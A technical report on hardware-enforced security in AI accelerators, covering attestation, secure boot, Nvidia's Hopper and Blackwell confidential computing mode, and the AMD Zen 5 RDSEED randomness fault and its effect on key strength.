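# Reliability of hardware-enforced security features in AI accelerators

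## How a chip proves what it is and what it runs

AI accelerators are processors built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs). They work alongside a central processor (CPU) in servers that often belong to someone other than the people whose data and models they handle. Manufacturers therefore build security features into the chips and their firmware, the software that runs a chip's internal processors below the operating system. These features store secret keys, block firmware that the manufacturer has not approved, and shield data from the server's owner. They also support attestation, in which the chip produces a signed report of its identity and the firmware it has loaded, and a remote party, called the verifier, checks the report and decides whether to trust the machine.

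A customer who rents an accelerator needs proof of what the chip is and what it runs because the provider controls everything else the customer can see. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology for protecting rented virtual machines, notes that a dishonest host could otherwise run the work unencrypted, alter the code before loading it, or pass off another program as the right one. Some governments and researchers propose using the same features for on-chip governance mechanisms, which are hardware or firmware that verifies or limits the use of an AI chip on behalf of a regulator or treaty partner. Both uses depend on parts that can break without any visible sign.

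The shielded area inside the chip is called a trusted execution environment (TEE), or secure enclave. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from the field's industry body, the Confidential Computing Consortium, defines a TEE as an environment in which outsiders cannot read or change the data in use, or change the code. Outsiders include the host's operating system, its administrators and the owner of the infrastructure. Confidential computing means running workloads inside TEEs on a CPU, a GPU or both. Nvidia has offered it on GPUs since its Hopper generation.

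### A secret in the silicon

An accelerator's proof of identity starts with a secret number, which the factory writes into fuses, tiny links in the silicon that can be set only once. The CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification, which describes an open-source security block for data-centre chips, lets the factory obtain this number from the chip's own random-number generator, from a machine outside the chip, or from a mixture of the two. In Caliptra, the fuses hold the number in scrambled form, and only the hardware can unscramble it, which it does briefly at each cold start.

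The chip uses the secret number to derive a key pair, which consists of two mathematically linked numbers called the secret key and the public key. The holder of the secret key can compute a digital signature on a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits both the message and the key. Deriving the secret key from the public key would take more computation than any attacker can perform, provided that the secret number was unpredictable.

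A verifier cannot tell from a public key alone who holds the matching private key, so the factory reads the public key out of the chip and the manufacturer signs a certificate, a short document stating that the key belongs to a genuine chip of its make. Certificates can form a chain, in which each key signs the certificate for the next key. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes such a chain for the ConnectX-8, a network adapter. Three certificates come with the device's software image, the factory adds a fourth in write-protected memory, and the device generates the rest each time it starts. The last key in the chain signs the measurements. A verifier that trusts only the manufacturer's root certificate, the first in the chain, can follow the signatures down to that key.

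The fused secret and the first code that uses it belong to the root of trust, the small part of a chip that everything else relies on to behave correctly. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), a reference model from the body that publishes internet standards, uses the term for components that a manufacturer has to vouch for because there is no lower layer to inspect them and produce evidence about them.

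### Starting up

When an accelerator powers on, the first code to run is the boot ROM, which the manufacturer fixes in the silicon and cannot replace afterwards. It fetches the next piece of firmware and computes its hash. A hash function turns a file of any length into a fingerprint of fixed length, 384 bits in Caliptra's case. Changing one character of the file produces a very different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same fingerprint.

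Secure boot allows firmware to run only if its digital signature is valid. The boot ROM computes a hash of the firmware, checks the manufacturer's signature against it, and halts or refuses the firmware if they do not match. An old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so chips can also store a minimum version number in fuses and refuse anything older. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) claim in NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that the root of trust and secure boot together ensure that the GPU "will always run only authenticated and uncorrupted firmware". This guarantee depends on the checking code having no faults and the manufacturer's signing key staying secret.

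Secure boot checks firmware locally, but it gives a remote party no evidence of the result. The chip therefore also records each hash as a measurement, a cryptographic fingerprint of firmware or configuration kept for later reporting. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, a ROM measures a bootloader before starting it, and the bootloader then measures the operating system's kernel before starting that. Because of this order, no layer has to measure itself. A layer must also be unable to alter the measurement that the layer below recorded of it.

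Caliptra ties the measurements to the keys as well. Leaving out some inputs, the scheme for successive pieces of firmware is:

*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, H(firmware 1))

*s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, H(firmware 2))

H is the hash function, and HMAC is a hash that takes a secret as an additional input. Each stage derives its key pair from its own secret, *s*. Changing a single bit of a stage's firmware changes its secret and therefore its key pair, and the certificate that the previous stage issues for the new public key contains the altered measurement. The first step also mixes in the chip's security state, such as whether someone has unlocked its debugging ports. Each stage passes on the next stage's secret but not its own, so an attacker who takes over a later stage's firmware cannot impersonate an earlier stage.

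### The challenge and the answer

Suppose a bank wants to run a confidential model on this accelerator and acts as its own verifier. The exchange goes as follows.

1. The bank sends a nonce, a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The chip puts the nonce together with its measurements and signs the whole with its attestation key, the secret key reserved for such reports.
3. The bank follows the certificate chain from the attestation key up to the manufacturer's root certificate, and checks that the manufacturer has not revoked any certificate on the way.
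4. It checks the signature, and checks that the nonce is the one it sent. An old report, recorded and played back, fails here.
5. It compares the measurements with reference values, a list of fingerprints of approved firmware that usually comes from the manufacturer.

If every step succeeds, the bank releases its data or the key that decrypts it. The bank has learnt only that, after it sent its nonce, these measurements were signed by something holding a secret key whose public half the manufacturer had certified.

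A hash identifies the measured code but cannot show whether the code is any good. Firmware with a serious bug can pass the check until someone finds the bug and the keeper of the approved list removes that firmware. The signature also cannot show that the key is still secret. An attacker who has copied the key to a laptop can answer the bank's challenge with any measurements they like, without using the accelerator.

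The report also does not establish that the measured code is still running. The nonce shows when the chip signed the report, but not when it took the measurements. Birkholz and colleagues note that a chip may have taken them long before signing, and that its state can change immediately after producing the report. If a chip measures its firmware at start-up on Monday and an intruder exploits a bug to take control of the running program on Wednesday, the chip can still sign Monday's accurate measurements on Friday.

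Measurements also cover only part of the system. In the thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* on Nvidia's developer forum, a user studying attestation on Hopper GPUs described loading a modified kernel driver, the CPU-side program that controls the GPU. The GPU's measurements still matched the approved values. A reply explained that the measurements cover the GPU's firmware and fuses, and that Nvidia's attestation does not check the kernel driver directly. Attestation of the CPU side has to cover the driver, so a customer who checked only the GPU would have missed the change. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI likewise concludes in a position paper that confidential computing is "not sufficient on its own to secure an entire system".

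### Loud and silent failure

Birkholz and colleagues allow a verifier's result to be as simple as yes or no. A toy verifier that carries out the five steps above and gives its operator only a "pass" or "fail" is enough to show the central difficulty.

| What is true of the machine | Output | Kind of outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Approved firmware, key secret | pass | correct |
| Unapproved firmware, correctly measured | fail | loud failure |
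| Sound hardware with a configuration missing from the list | fail | false alarm |
| Attestation key copied to another computer | pass | silent failure |
| Approved firmware, taken over after start-up | pass | silent failure |

In a loud failure, protection is lost and the output changes, so the operator can see it. A silent failure occurs when a security function stops protecting but still reports success.

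Attestation can raise false alarms. An Nvidia advisory describes a repair for certain Hopper GPUs that permanently disables faulty memory channels by setting fuses. The repaired GPUs worked normally, but the repair had changed their measurements. Older driver versions did not recognise the new values, so attestation failed even though nobody had breached anything. The operator loses time over such an alarm but knows there is something to investigate. Attestation only checks whether measurements match a list, so its safety depends on how carefully someone drew up that list.

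A little probability shows why silent failures are so much harder to deal with. Let *O* be the odds, before any check, that a machine's protection has failed. After a pass, Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

*O* × P(pass | protection failed) / P(pass | protection intact)

If a chip is running unapproved firmware and measures it correctly, it will almost never pass attestation, so a pass is strong evidence that this particular fault is absent. But a pass is almost certain whether or not a key has been copied, so even a thousand passes don't change the odds that it has been. To learn about such a fault, an operator needs information from outside the protocol, for example from researchers who take the chip apart or from a manufacturer's audit.

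### Where the silence comes from

Four stages in the life of the accelerator offer openings for silent failure. They differ in who could notice.

Problems can start when the factory or the chip generates the keys. If a faulty generator produces only 2³² of the 2²⁵⁶ values it should choose among, an attacker can try all of them, roughly four billion, on ordinary computers until one matches the chip's public key. Signatures made with the weak key still verify, because verification checks only whether a signature fits a key, not how the key was chosen. If the factory generates keys outside the chip and copies them in, each key has to exist unencrypted somewhere along the way, as Birkholz and colleagues observe. If the chip generates its own key, an intruder on the production line may try to get a different public key certified in its place, which the first version of Caliptra could not fully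 prevent alone. The Confidential Computing Consortium places attacks at the time of key generation outside the scope of confidential computing, so a product can meet its definition and still be vulnerable to them.

Secure boot can also fail at the signature check, even if the cryptography is sound. The check ends in a decision to continue or stop, and a programming error or a well-timed disturbance of the supply voltage can make the chip continue when it should stop. The consequences depend on which layer the unauthorised code replaces. If an intact lower layer measures the code before it runs, the verifier still receives the unfamiliar fingerprint and can detect the failure. If the code replaces the layer that takes or signs the measurements, it can supply the approved values and the failure goes undetected.

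Recording measurements can go wrong even when the keys and signature checks are sound. A recorder may skip a component, let later software overwrite an entry, or accept a false value from another part of the chip. Designers can sometimes make these silent failures detectable. Caliptra's boot ROM can hold at most eight measurements before the main Caliptra firmware starts, and if the surrounding chip submits more, the specification requires attestation to stay disabled until the next cold restart. The verifier then gets no report instead of an incomplete one.

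An attacker can still forge attestations by stealing the attestation key or a secret from which it can be derived. The manufacturer can revoke certificates only after it learns of the theft, and some identities are hard to replace. Caliptra's factory-issued identity certificate, for example, cannot be renewed and does not expire until the end of the year 9999. In case the factory secret is stolen, the design gives the buyer two small banks of unused fuses. The buyer can write new random values to them to create a second identity, which someone who stole the factory secret earlier cannot derive. That thief can still use the factory identity to vouch for a forged second identity, so the specification warns buyers not to accept the factory identity as the only proof when they register the new one.

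### Three kinds of adversary

The likelihood of each of these failures depends on who is trying to cause it. Security engineers record their assumptions in a threat model, which lists the attackers and kinds of access they claim the design can resist.

The remote software attacker may be a criminal who breaks in over the network or another customer on the same machine. This attacker has no access to the building, so they have to work through software, by exploiting bugs in firmware or taking timing measurements that reveal something about a secret computation. Confidential computing and most ordinary security measures are meant to stop such attackers.

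The cloud operator has much more control over the machine. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) sets out a threat model for Nvidia's GPUs in which the adversary may control the host's operating system and start-up firmware, watch and alter traffic between the CPU and GPU, load different firmware onto the GPU, or remove the card from the server. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) are mainly meant to protect against this adversary. They do not guarantee service, since an operator can always cut the power. An operator who wants to stay in business is also under some restraint, because staff might reveal an attack and drive customers away.

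An owner with physical possession can do all of this without that restraint. The owner can keep the chip for years, take it to a laboratory and destroy several chips to learn how to open another. MITRE (2026), an American research organisation, notes in a draft threat model for remote attestation that adversaries of embedded devices commonly have physical access, and treats the adversary as one of the critical differences between those devices and confidential computing. Birkholz and colleagues note that a verifier may reasonably trust a device on its own premises and distrust the same device in someone else's hands.

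Commercial designs aim to resist only some physical attacks. The Consortium's definition of a TEE counts anyone with physical access as an outsider, but its threat model is narrower. It includes what it calls basic physical attacks, such as tapping the connections between chips or extracting data from chilled memory modules, and excludes long or invasive ones, such as scraping a chip open or probing it with an electron microscope. Nertney and Mandakolathur also exclude sophisticated physical attacks on Nvidia's GPUs. Caliptra's specification includes heating, cooling, listening and electrical interference, but excludes any attack that requires taking the lid off the chip package.

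The Consortium says it aims to make attacks by the machine's owner economically unattractive. It concedes that absolute security does not exist, and names nation states among the attackers who may weigh the costs differently. This approach is probably reasonable for a bank that rents GPUs from a large cloud company. But under an export control or a treaty, the party being checked may be the chip's owner, backed by a state. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, judges that the attestation companies sell today still falls substantially short of what could withstand a state with physical possession of the hardware, though the gap is narrowing.

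## Nvidia's confidential computing mode on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs

Nvidia shipped the first commercial GPU TEE with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and kept it in Hopper's successor, Blackwell. Academic designs came earlier, but the researchers behind them could not modify Nvidia's chips. Gu and colleagues cite the example of Graviton, a 2018 proposal to change the GPU's command processor, which its designers could test only in emulation.

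The GPU's TEE extends one that the CPU already provides. The customer's software runs in a confidential virtual machine, and the CPU encrypts that machine's memory with a key that the host's software never holds. Intel's version of this technology is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. The model and its inputs then travel to the GPU over PCIe, the standard connection between a server's CPU and its cards, and the operator can record or alter that traffic.

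Nvidia moves data between the virtual machine and the GPU through bounce buffers, areas of ordinary memory that the host, the virtual machine and the GPU can all read. Software in the virtual machine encrypts the data and places it in a buffer. The GPU fetches it and decrypts it into the Compute Protected Region, a part of the GPU's memory that the host cannot access. This region can take up about 90% of the GPU's memory. Results come back the same way.

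### How outsiders reconstructed the design

Nvidia has published overviews of its confidential computing mode and patents on it, but no full specification. A team at IBM Research and Ohio State University has reconstructed much of the missing detail. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) is the team's first account, which they revised for a conference in 2026.

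The team worked on a server with AMD processors and eight H100s, passing one GPU at a time to a confidential virtual machine. Two of Nvidia's drivers are open source, so the researchers added code that logged which part of the GPU each call went to. CUDA, the platform on which customers' GPU programs run, is closed source, so they loaded modified libraries underneath it and watched which functions it called. They then compared the logs with Nvidia's patents, a white paper, a conference talk and a forum post by an Nvidia engineer.

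This method gives good evidence about everything that passes between the drivers and the GPU, but much weaker evidence about what happens inside the GPU, whose firmware is closed. The researchers label several of their conclusions about the GPU's internals as speculation.

### The internal processors and the start-up sequence

Four kinds of engine inside the GPU handle security. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first and checks the firmware that follows. The GPU System Processor (GSP) runs the control plane, initialising the GPU and managing its resources on instructions from the driver. The Secure Processor (SEC2) verifies signed commands, decrypts incoming data and wipes memory. Copy engines move data in bulk and contain hardware for encrypting and decrypting it.

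The start-up sequence on Hopper, as Gu and colleagues reconstruct it, runs as follows.

1. The FSP's boot ROM checks the FSP's firmware. Some boards also carry an external security chip from Microchip, which checks the same firmware separately.
2. The driver in the customer's virtual machine loads two firmware images for the GSP into unprotected memory. It sends the FSP the location of the first image, with its hashes, public keys and signatures.
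3. The FSP copies that image, verifies its signature and lets it run.
4. The first image copies the second, which is the GSP's main firmware, into the GPU's memory, checks it and starts it.
5. The GSP starts SEC2.

The copying in steps 3 and 4 matters because the host can write to unprotected memory. If the GPU checked an image there and ran it from the same place, the host could swap the image between the check and the start.

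The evidence for step 5 is thin because it comes from the engineer's forum post, and the handover takes place inside the chip, where the researchers could not observe it. Public sources also conflict on which processor signs attestation reports and switches the GPU into confidential mode. It is SEC2 according to Nvidia's patents, but the FSP according to a 2023 talk at Nvidia's GTC conference. Gu and colleagues consider the difference irrelevant to security because customers have to trust both processors anyway. That is fair for a customer choosing a GPU, but less so for anyone assessing a newly found firmware bug, because a bug is far more serious in a processor that can read the attestation key.

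### Agreeing on keys

Encrypted transfers need keys that the driver and the GPU share and the host does not know. The two sides agree on them under the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for authenticating a device and opening an encrypted session with it. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the session uses a Diffie–Hellman exchange. In the textbook version, both sides know a large prime *p* and a number *g*. The driver picks a secret number *a* and sends *g*ᵃ mod *p*, and the GPU picks a secret *b* and sends *g*ᵇ mod *p*. Each side raises the number it received to the power of its own secret, and both arrive at the same result:

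(*g*ᵇ)ᵃ mod *p* = (*g*ᵃ)ᵇ mod *p*

The host sees both messages but cannot feasibly work out the shared secret from them. The exchange alone does not identify who is at the other end, so a host in the middle could run a separate exchange with each side. SPDM therefore also has the device authenticate itself.

The driver and the GPU derive all their working keys from this one shared secret. The list that Gu and colleagues compiled for the H100 comes to 44:

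| Engine | What the keys protect | Keys |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | Commands and memory transfers, with one key for each direction, and two kinds of error message | 6 |
| SEC2 | Encryption and signing, with separate pairs for user programs, the kernel and memory wiping | 6 |
| Copy engines | Bulk data on eight logical engines, with separate keys for each direction and for user programs and the kernel | 32 |

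The separation limits the damage if one working key leaks, but not if the shared secret leaks, since anyone who holds that secret can derive all the working keys.

Nvidia uses AES-GCM, a cipher that produces an authentication tag along with each encrypted message. If someone alters the message in transit, the tag no longer matches and decryption fails. The cipher also takes an initialisation vector, which must be different for every message encrypted under the same key. Each end keeps its own counter for this and advances it after every message. If the host replays a recorded message, the receiver's counter no longer matches the one used to encrypt it, and the check fails.

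Eventually a key runs out of fresh counts and the two ends need a new one. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes (NVIDIA, 2025) list modes in which the two ends could not replace keys during a session, including the mode for groups of eight Hopper GPUs. In that mode, transfers fail and the application crashes when the counts run out. The crash at least makes the failure visible. If the software reused old counts instead, the application would keep running with weaker encryption and no sign of a problem. The notes also describe a slower risk in that mode, in which an attacker with full control of the host can collect large amounts of text encrypted under one key and try to break the encryption. The remedy is to shut down and restart the virtual machine.

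### Closing the host's other routes

In confidential mode, a firewall blocks the host from the GPU's protected memory and most of its control registers, the small storage cells that configure the hardware and report its state. Normally the host can access the registers through a 16-megabyte range of addresses and the GPU's memory through a second range. Without the firewall, encrypting PCIe traffic would achieve little, because the host could read the GPU's memory directly or change its settings.

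To test the firewall, Gu and colleagues wrote a program that read the whole register range four bytes at a time, which takes about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero. Most of those addresses had nothing for the firewall to hide, since about 92% of the range returned an error or a zero even with the mode off. The number of addresses that returned an actual value is therefore a fairer measure. It fell from roughly 333,000, or 7.94% of the range, to 1,042 with the mode on.

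Nvidia has not documented what those 1,042 addresses contain. Some must remain open for the operator to manage the card, but outsiders cannot tell whether any of them reveal information about a customer's work. The researchers asked Nvidia to explain the addresses. Their program only read the registers, so it did not show which ones the host can still write to.

Most servers also have a management controller, a small separate computer that lets technicians inspect and repair the machine remotely and could give an attacker another way in. Nertney and Mandakolathur state that in confidential mode the GPU gives this controller only anonymous information about the card's health. They say the GPU also disables its debugging port and its performance counters, whose readings could reveal what a program is doing.

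### The attestation report and its dependence on the CPU

The H100's attestation follows the general scheme of nonce, certificates and reference values, and Gu and colleagues describe the details. The GPU derives its attestation key from a fused secret mixed with firmware measurements, much as Caliptra does. The GPU supplies the bottom two certificates in a chain of five, and the driver supplies the rest, including the root. Because a compromised driver could supply a false root, the verifier replaces it with its own copy. The verifier then checks with an Nvidia service whether any of the certificates have been revoked.

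The report holds 64 measurement records and the versions of the driver and the card's start-up firmware. The verifier uses those versions to download signed lists of approved values from Nvidia, one for the driver and one for the firmware, and compares the records with them. Any mismatch counts as a failure, which is why the sound Hopper GPUs with repaired memory failed attestation.

The driver blocks work on the GPU until the attestation software, or the user manually, sets a marker called the GPU-Ready bit, so the attestation result alone does not enable the GPU. NVIDIA lists as a known issue that the bit is set from the start in developer mode, which reopens the performance counters. Attestation fails for a GPU in that mode, so a customer will notice the problem by running attestation but not by checking only the bit.

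The verifier in this scheme runs inside the confidential virtual machine, so the customer can trust its result only after the CPU's own attestation confirms that the virtual machine is genuine and runs the expected software. The virtual machine also holds the data before it goes to the GPU and has full rights to configure the GPU. If an attacker breaks into the virtual machine, the GPU's protection fails too, even if the GPU itself is secure. Gu and colleagues cite eight studies of flaws in SEV-SNP and four in TDX, published between 2022 and 2026.

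A valid GPU attestation report proves little if the CPU's evidence is false. In the TEE.fail attack, researchers combined forged CPU evidence with a genuine report from a GPU elsewhere.

### What still crosses in the open

Once the machine is running, data moves between the virtual machine and the GPU along six paths. Nvidia added protection to each individually because it had to keep older software working. Gu and colleagues examined each path and reported their findings to Nvidia's security team.

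| Path | What the host can see or change |
|---|---|
| Commands between driver and GSP | Message headers and queue positions; the host can also alter the positions |
| Memory transfers between driver and GSP | Hints about the size of a transfer, from its timing |
| Reports of memory errors | A counter that moves with each error |
| Unified memory, which moves data automatically between CPU and GPU | Queue entries, positions and completion signals of the SEC2 channel |
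| Memory wiping | The wiping commands; the host can also alter the completion signals |
| CUDA programs | Unknown |

In the first path, the driver encrypts the content of each command but leaves the headers readable, along with a table that lists where every part of the queue lies in memory. The table's first entry is its own address, so an attacker can find it among gigabytes of other data by checking each page of memory for one that begins with its own address. The attacker can then use the table to find the queue and follow which commands are active. By changing the queue positions, the attacker might also make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands. The researchers located the structures in memory, but they present this manipulation as a possibility and do not describe carrying it out.

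The timing leak is smaller. The team recorded 4,394 transfers over the life of one virtual machine and found that those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes. An observer could tell large transfers from small ones without learning what was in them.

Memory wiping keeps one customer's data from the next. The driver signs its wiping commands, so the host can read but not change them. SEC2 can decrypt but not encrypt, and it reports that a wipe is complete through an unprotected signal. If a forged signal caused the driver to treat memory as clean before SEC2 had wiped it, the failure would be silent. Gu and colleagues note that the host could manipulate the signal, but they do not show that this would make leftover data readable. As a separate safeguard, SEC2 can still reset the GPU and wipe its memory and keys before the memory becomes visible outside.

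The researchers could not fully check the most important path, CUDA, which carries the customer's data, model weights and program code. They saw CUDA fetch encryption keys from the driver, but the software that uses those keys is closed-source, so they could only describe what it should protect.

Two later performance studies, both from companies that work in confidential computing, partly fill this gap for Blackwell. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, monitored the decryption function in the virtual machine while they copied 8.25 GiB of data from a GPU. They counted 17,505 calls, which together processed 8.44 GiB. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, disabled the CPU instructions that speed up AES, and the transfer rate fell from 40.4 to 5.5 gigabytes per second. Both results strongly suggest that large transfers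 are encrypted. They don't show whether CUDA also protects smaller items, such as the arguments and launch settings of each program, or whether it handles keys and counts correctly.

### Whether the GPU encrypts its own memory

Sources disagree on whether data stays encrypted in GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid write that it does, but their study measured speed and took the security guarantees as given. Gu and colleagues write in their 2025 paper that the GPU relies on access control alone to protect the memory inside its package.

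Nvidia's white paper is unclear about whether GPU memory is encrypted. Nertney and Mandakolathur refer in passing to keys "used to encrypt and decrypt the virtual machine and GPU memories", which could mean encrypted storage or just encrypted transfers. Nvidia's release notes describe three types of GPU, but mention encrypting traffic between the GPU and its memory for only one of them, the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition. The entries for Hopper and for the B200, Blackwell's main data-centre model at the time, don't mention such encryption.

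The difference is due to where the memory sits. The RTX PRO 6000 uses external memory chips, and someone with access to the card could tap their connections. Hopper and the B200 use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is inside the same package as the processor. An attacker would have to open the package to tap it, and Nvidia's threat model excludes such attacks.

Hopper and the B200 therefore most likely keep data unencrypted in HBM behind a firewall, though the release notes only imply this by omission. Yin and Wang describe the newer B300 in the same way, but they cite Gu and colleagues, whose experiments were on the H100. In Yin and Wang's own measurements, large matrix multiplications ran at 99.8% of normal speed in confidential mode. This is consistent with unencrypted memory but does not prove it, because dedicated hardware might also encrypt memory with little slowdown.

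This design choice matters mainly when the chip's owner is the adversary, because only the packaging then prevents the owner from accessing the data. The firewall also does not protect against errors within the memory itself, such as the bit flips that Rowhammer attacks cause.

### Several GPUs and the switches between them

Large models need more than one GPU. Nvidia connects GPUs within a server with NVLink, a fast link that runs through switch chips called NVSwitches. The confidential computing modes of Hopper and Blackwell differ most in how they handle this link.

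| | Hopper | Blackwell data-centre GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Memory in the package | Firewall | Probably firewall |
| Link between CPU and GPU | Encrypted, through bounce buffers | Encrypted, through bounce buffers, with a direct route planned |
| NVLink between GPUs | Not encrypted | Encrypted |
| Confidential use of several GPUs | All eight GPUs and four switches go to one customer | One, two, four or eight GPUs per customer, on shared switches |

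Hopper leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted to preserve performance, according to an Nvidia presentation cited by Gu and colleagues. Its multi-GPU mode, Protected PCIe, instead assigns the whole group of GPUs and switches to one customer. This keeps other customers off the links but does not protect against an operator who can tap the links or switches. A customer using a single H100 in confidential mode does not face this risk.

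Blackwell encrypts NVLink, which lets customers share the switches. Yin and Wang tested this on a server with eight B300s. Two GPUs in one confidential virtual machine exchanged data at 510 gigabytes per second, and when two customers' virtual machines ran side by side, each detected only its own two GPUs. A bug in the host's switch-management software kept them from running programs across all eight GPUs while they had the server. They relied on the driver's status report as evidence that NVLink was encrypting traffic and did not capture any traffic to confirm it.

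Blackwell is also meant to replace bounce buffers with a direct route, in which the hardware encrypts the PCIe link and the GPU reads the virtual machine's memory itself. Programmers would then no longer have to decide item by item what to encrypt, the approach that left the gaps in the six paths. Nertney and Mandakolathur described the direct route in August 2025, but Gu and colleagues found that Nvidia's version 590 driver still supported only bounce buffers on both generations. The Linux kernel gained its first support for the direct route in February 2026.

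Shared switches create a new dependence on the operator. Fabric Manager, a program on the host, divides the GPUs into groups and programs the switches before a customer's virtual machine starts. The customer can attest the CPU and each GPU, and can see from inside the virtual machine whether the links are healthy and which GPUs they connect. Yin and Wang point out that the customer cannot verify which version of Fabric Manager set up the group, how the operator configured it, or which routes the switches are using. Every attestation report can therefore be valid even though the operator, whom the TEE is supposed to exclude, controls how the GPUs connect.

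The severity of this problem depends on details that Nvidia has not published. If each pair of GPUs shares a key that no other device can obtain, the operator could block misdirected traffic or observe its volume and timing, but could not read it. If the operator's software can influence which devices receive those keys, the consequences would be worse. Yin and Wang do not demonstrate an attack, but they did encounter a harmless version of the problem when outdated Fabric Manager settings caused errors inside a virtual machine. They suggest moving Fabric Manager into a virtual machine that customers can attest, and having it sign the routes it sets.

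## Key generation with bad random numbers: AMD Zen 5 and Infineon

The encrypted link between a CPU and an Nvidia GPU is secret only if an attacker cannot guess either of the two random numbers used in its Diffie–Hellman exchange. A host that guessed the driver's number could compute the shared secret from the messages it relays and decrypt the traffic. Attestation would still succeed, because the GPU would be genuine and its firmware approved.

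A key of any length can have this weakness, because length sets only the maximum number of candidates an attacker has to try. A 256-bit key may be no harder to find than a four-digit PIN if the chip or program generated it predictably enough.

### Entropy and min-entropy

Cryptographers measure the unpredictability of a random source in bits. If the source produces the value *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, two common measures are:

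entropy = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

min-entropy = −log₂ (largest *p*ᵢ)

Entropy is an average over all possible values, while min-entropy depends only on the most likely value, which an attacker would try first. If all 2³² values of a 32-bit number are equally likely, both measures equal 32 bits.

Entropy and min-entropy diverge when one value is too common. Suppose a faulty source returns zero with probability 0.1 and otherwise returns one of the remaining values, all equally likely. Its entropy falls only slightly, to 29.3 bits. Its min-entropy, which depends only on the most common value, falls to log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, because an attacker who guesses zero is right one time in ten. *Recommendation for the Entropy Sources Used for Random Bit Generation*, a NIST standard by Sonmez Turan, Barker and colleagues in the US, uses min-entropy to rate hardware sources.

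### Zeros that counted as successes

Current AMD and Intel processors have two instructions that give programs random numbers. RDSEED returns numbers gathered from physical noise. RDRAND is faster and returns the output of an algorithm seeded by the same noise source. The noise source can run short, so each RDSEED call also sets a flag to 1 if it succeeded, or to 0 if it failed and the program should try again. When a call fails, the returned number is normally zero.

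On AMD's Zen 5 processors, RDSEED sometimes returned zero with the flag set to 1. Gregory Price's *[PATCH] x86/amd* (2025), sent to Linux kernel developers on 16 October 2025, was the first public report of the fault. The Tom's Hardware article *AMD confirms security vulnerability on Zen 5-based CPUs* describes the person who found it as an engineer at Meta.

Price reported false zeros in "over 10%" of the calls flagged as successful. He reproduced the fault by running two threads on every available core. One thread on each core called RDSEED continuously, while the others together filled and repeatedly accessed about 90% of the machine's memory. These conditions are far from normal use. In a separate stress test he posted later the same day, only 0.33% of RDSEED calls succeeded when many threads made them at once, compared with 99.99% of RDRAND calls.

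When almost every call fails, even rare mislabelling can account for a large share of the apparent successes. At a success rate of 0.33%, mislabelling about one call in 3,000 would be enough to make a tenth of the successes false zeros. The two tests differed, so the comparison is rough, but false zeros probably occur far less than 10% of the time on a lightly loaded server. AMD has not published a rate.

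Three months earlier, the Xen Project (2025), which makes software for running virtual machines, had described a cruder fault in an AMD chip on which RDSEED always returned the same value, with all 32 bits set to one. A program can detect that fault by comparing a few results. The Zen 5 fault is harder to detect because the false zeros were mixed with valid numbers, and a working generator also occasionally returns zero.

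### AMD's fixes and their side effects

AMD confirmed the fault on 23 October 2025 as CVE-2025-62626 and rated its severity 7.2 out of 10, or high. The fault affected only the 16-bit and 32-bit forms of RDSEED, not the 64-bit form. It affects the EPYC 9005 server processors, which host accelerators in data centres, among other products. AMD lists no affected GPUs, so the fault concerns the keys that software generates on the CPU beside the accelerator. AMD's bulletin does not mention the keys the CPU uses to sign its own attestation reports.

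On 28 October, AMD released new microcode for the EPYC 9005. Microcode is updatable code inside the processor that carries out some of its instructions. Firmware updates for desktop, laptop and embedded models followed between 10 November and 26 December. Until users could update, AMD suggested using the 64-bit form of RDSEED, hiding RDSEED from software, or treating every zero as a failure and trying again. Jason Donenfeld, who maintains the Linux kernel's random number generator, asked whether the last option was "such a good idea". He gave no reason, but a program that discards zeros still relies on the other values from a faulty source.

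H. Peter Anvin, another kernel developer, argued that RDSEED must never fail silently and that Linux should disable it widely until AMD knew the extent of the fault. Price's fix, which the developers merged on 28 October, checks the microcode version at boot and hides RDSEED if it is too old.

This made a previously silent failure visible. Within a week, users of CachyOS, a version of Linux that builds its programs for the newest processors, reported that their graphical interface no longer started, because Qt, a widely used software library, detected that RDSEED was missing and would not run. AMD had not yet released microcode for the users' desktop processors. Thomas Gleixner, a kernel maintainer, rejected the idea of exempting desktops, because their cryptography needs sound random numbers as much as a server's does.

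The fault in Linux's handling received its own entry, NVD's *CVE-2025-68313 Detail* (2025), in December. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2025-68313*, the original record rates its severity at 7.1 because predictable numbers could allow data to be exposed or falsified. Red Hat rates it at 5.5, expects only interruptions of service, and lists its kernel fixes as deferred. It does not explain why predictable numbers would interrupt service but not weaken keys. The higher score better describes the risk to a program that builds its keys directly from the 32-bit form.

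### What a 10% rate would do to a key

Imagine a program that fills a 256-bit AES key with eight 32-bit words from RDSEED, and suppose that each word is zero with probability 0.1. If the words are independent, their min-entropies add up:

8 × 3.32 ≈ 26.6 bits

The chance that all eight words are zero is then one in 100 million. AES works with an all-zero key as it does with any other.

Most keys from this program would still be very strong. The table shows how often each number of zero words occurs and how many candidates an attacker would have to try, counting the possible positions of the zeros.

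| Zero words in the key | Probability | Candidates to try |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | about 2²⁵⁶ |
| One | 38% | about 2²²⁷ |
| Two | 15% | about 2¹⁹⁷ |
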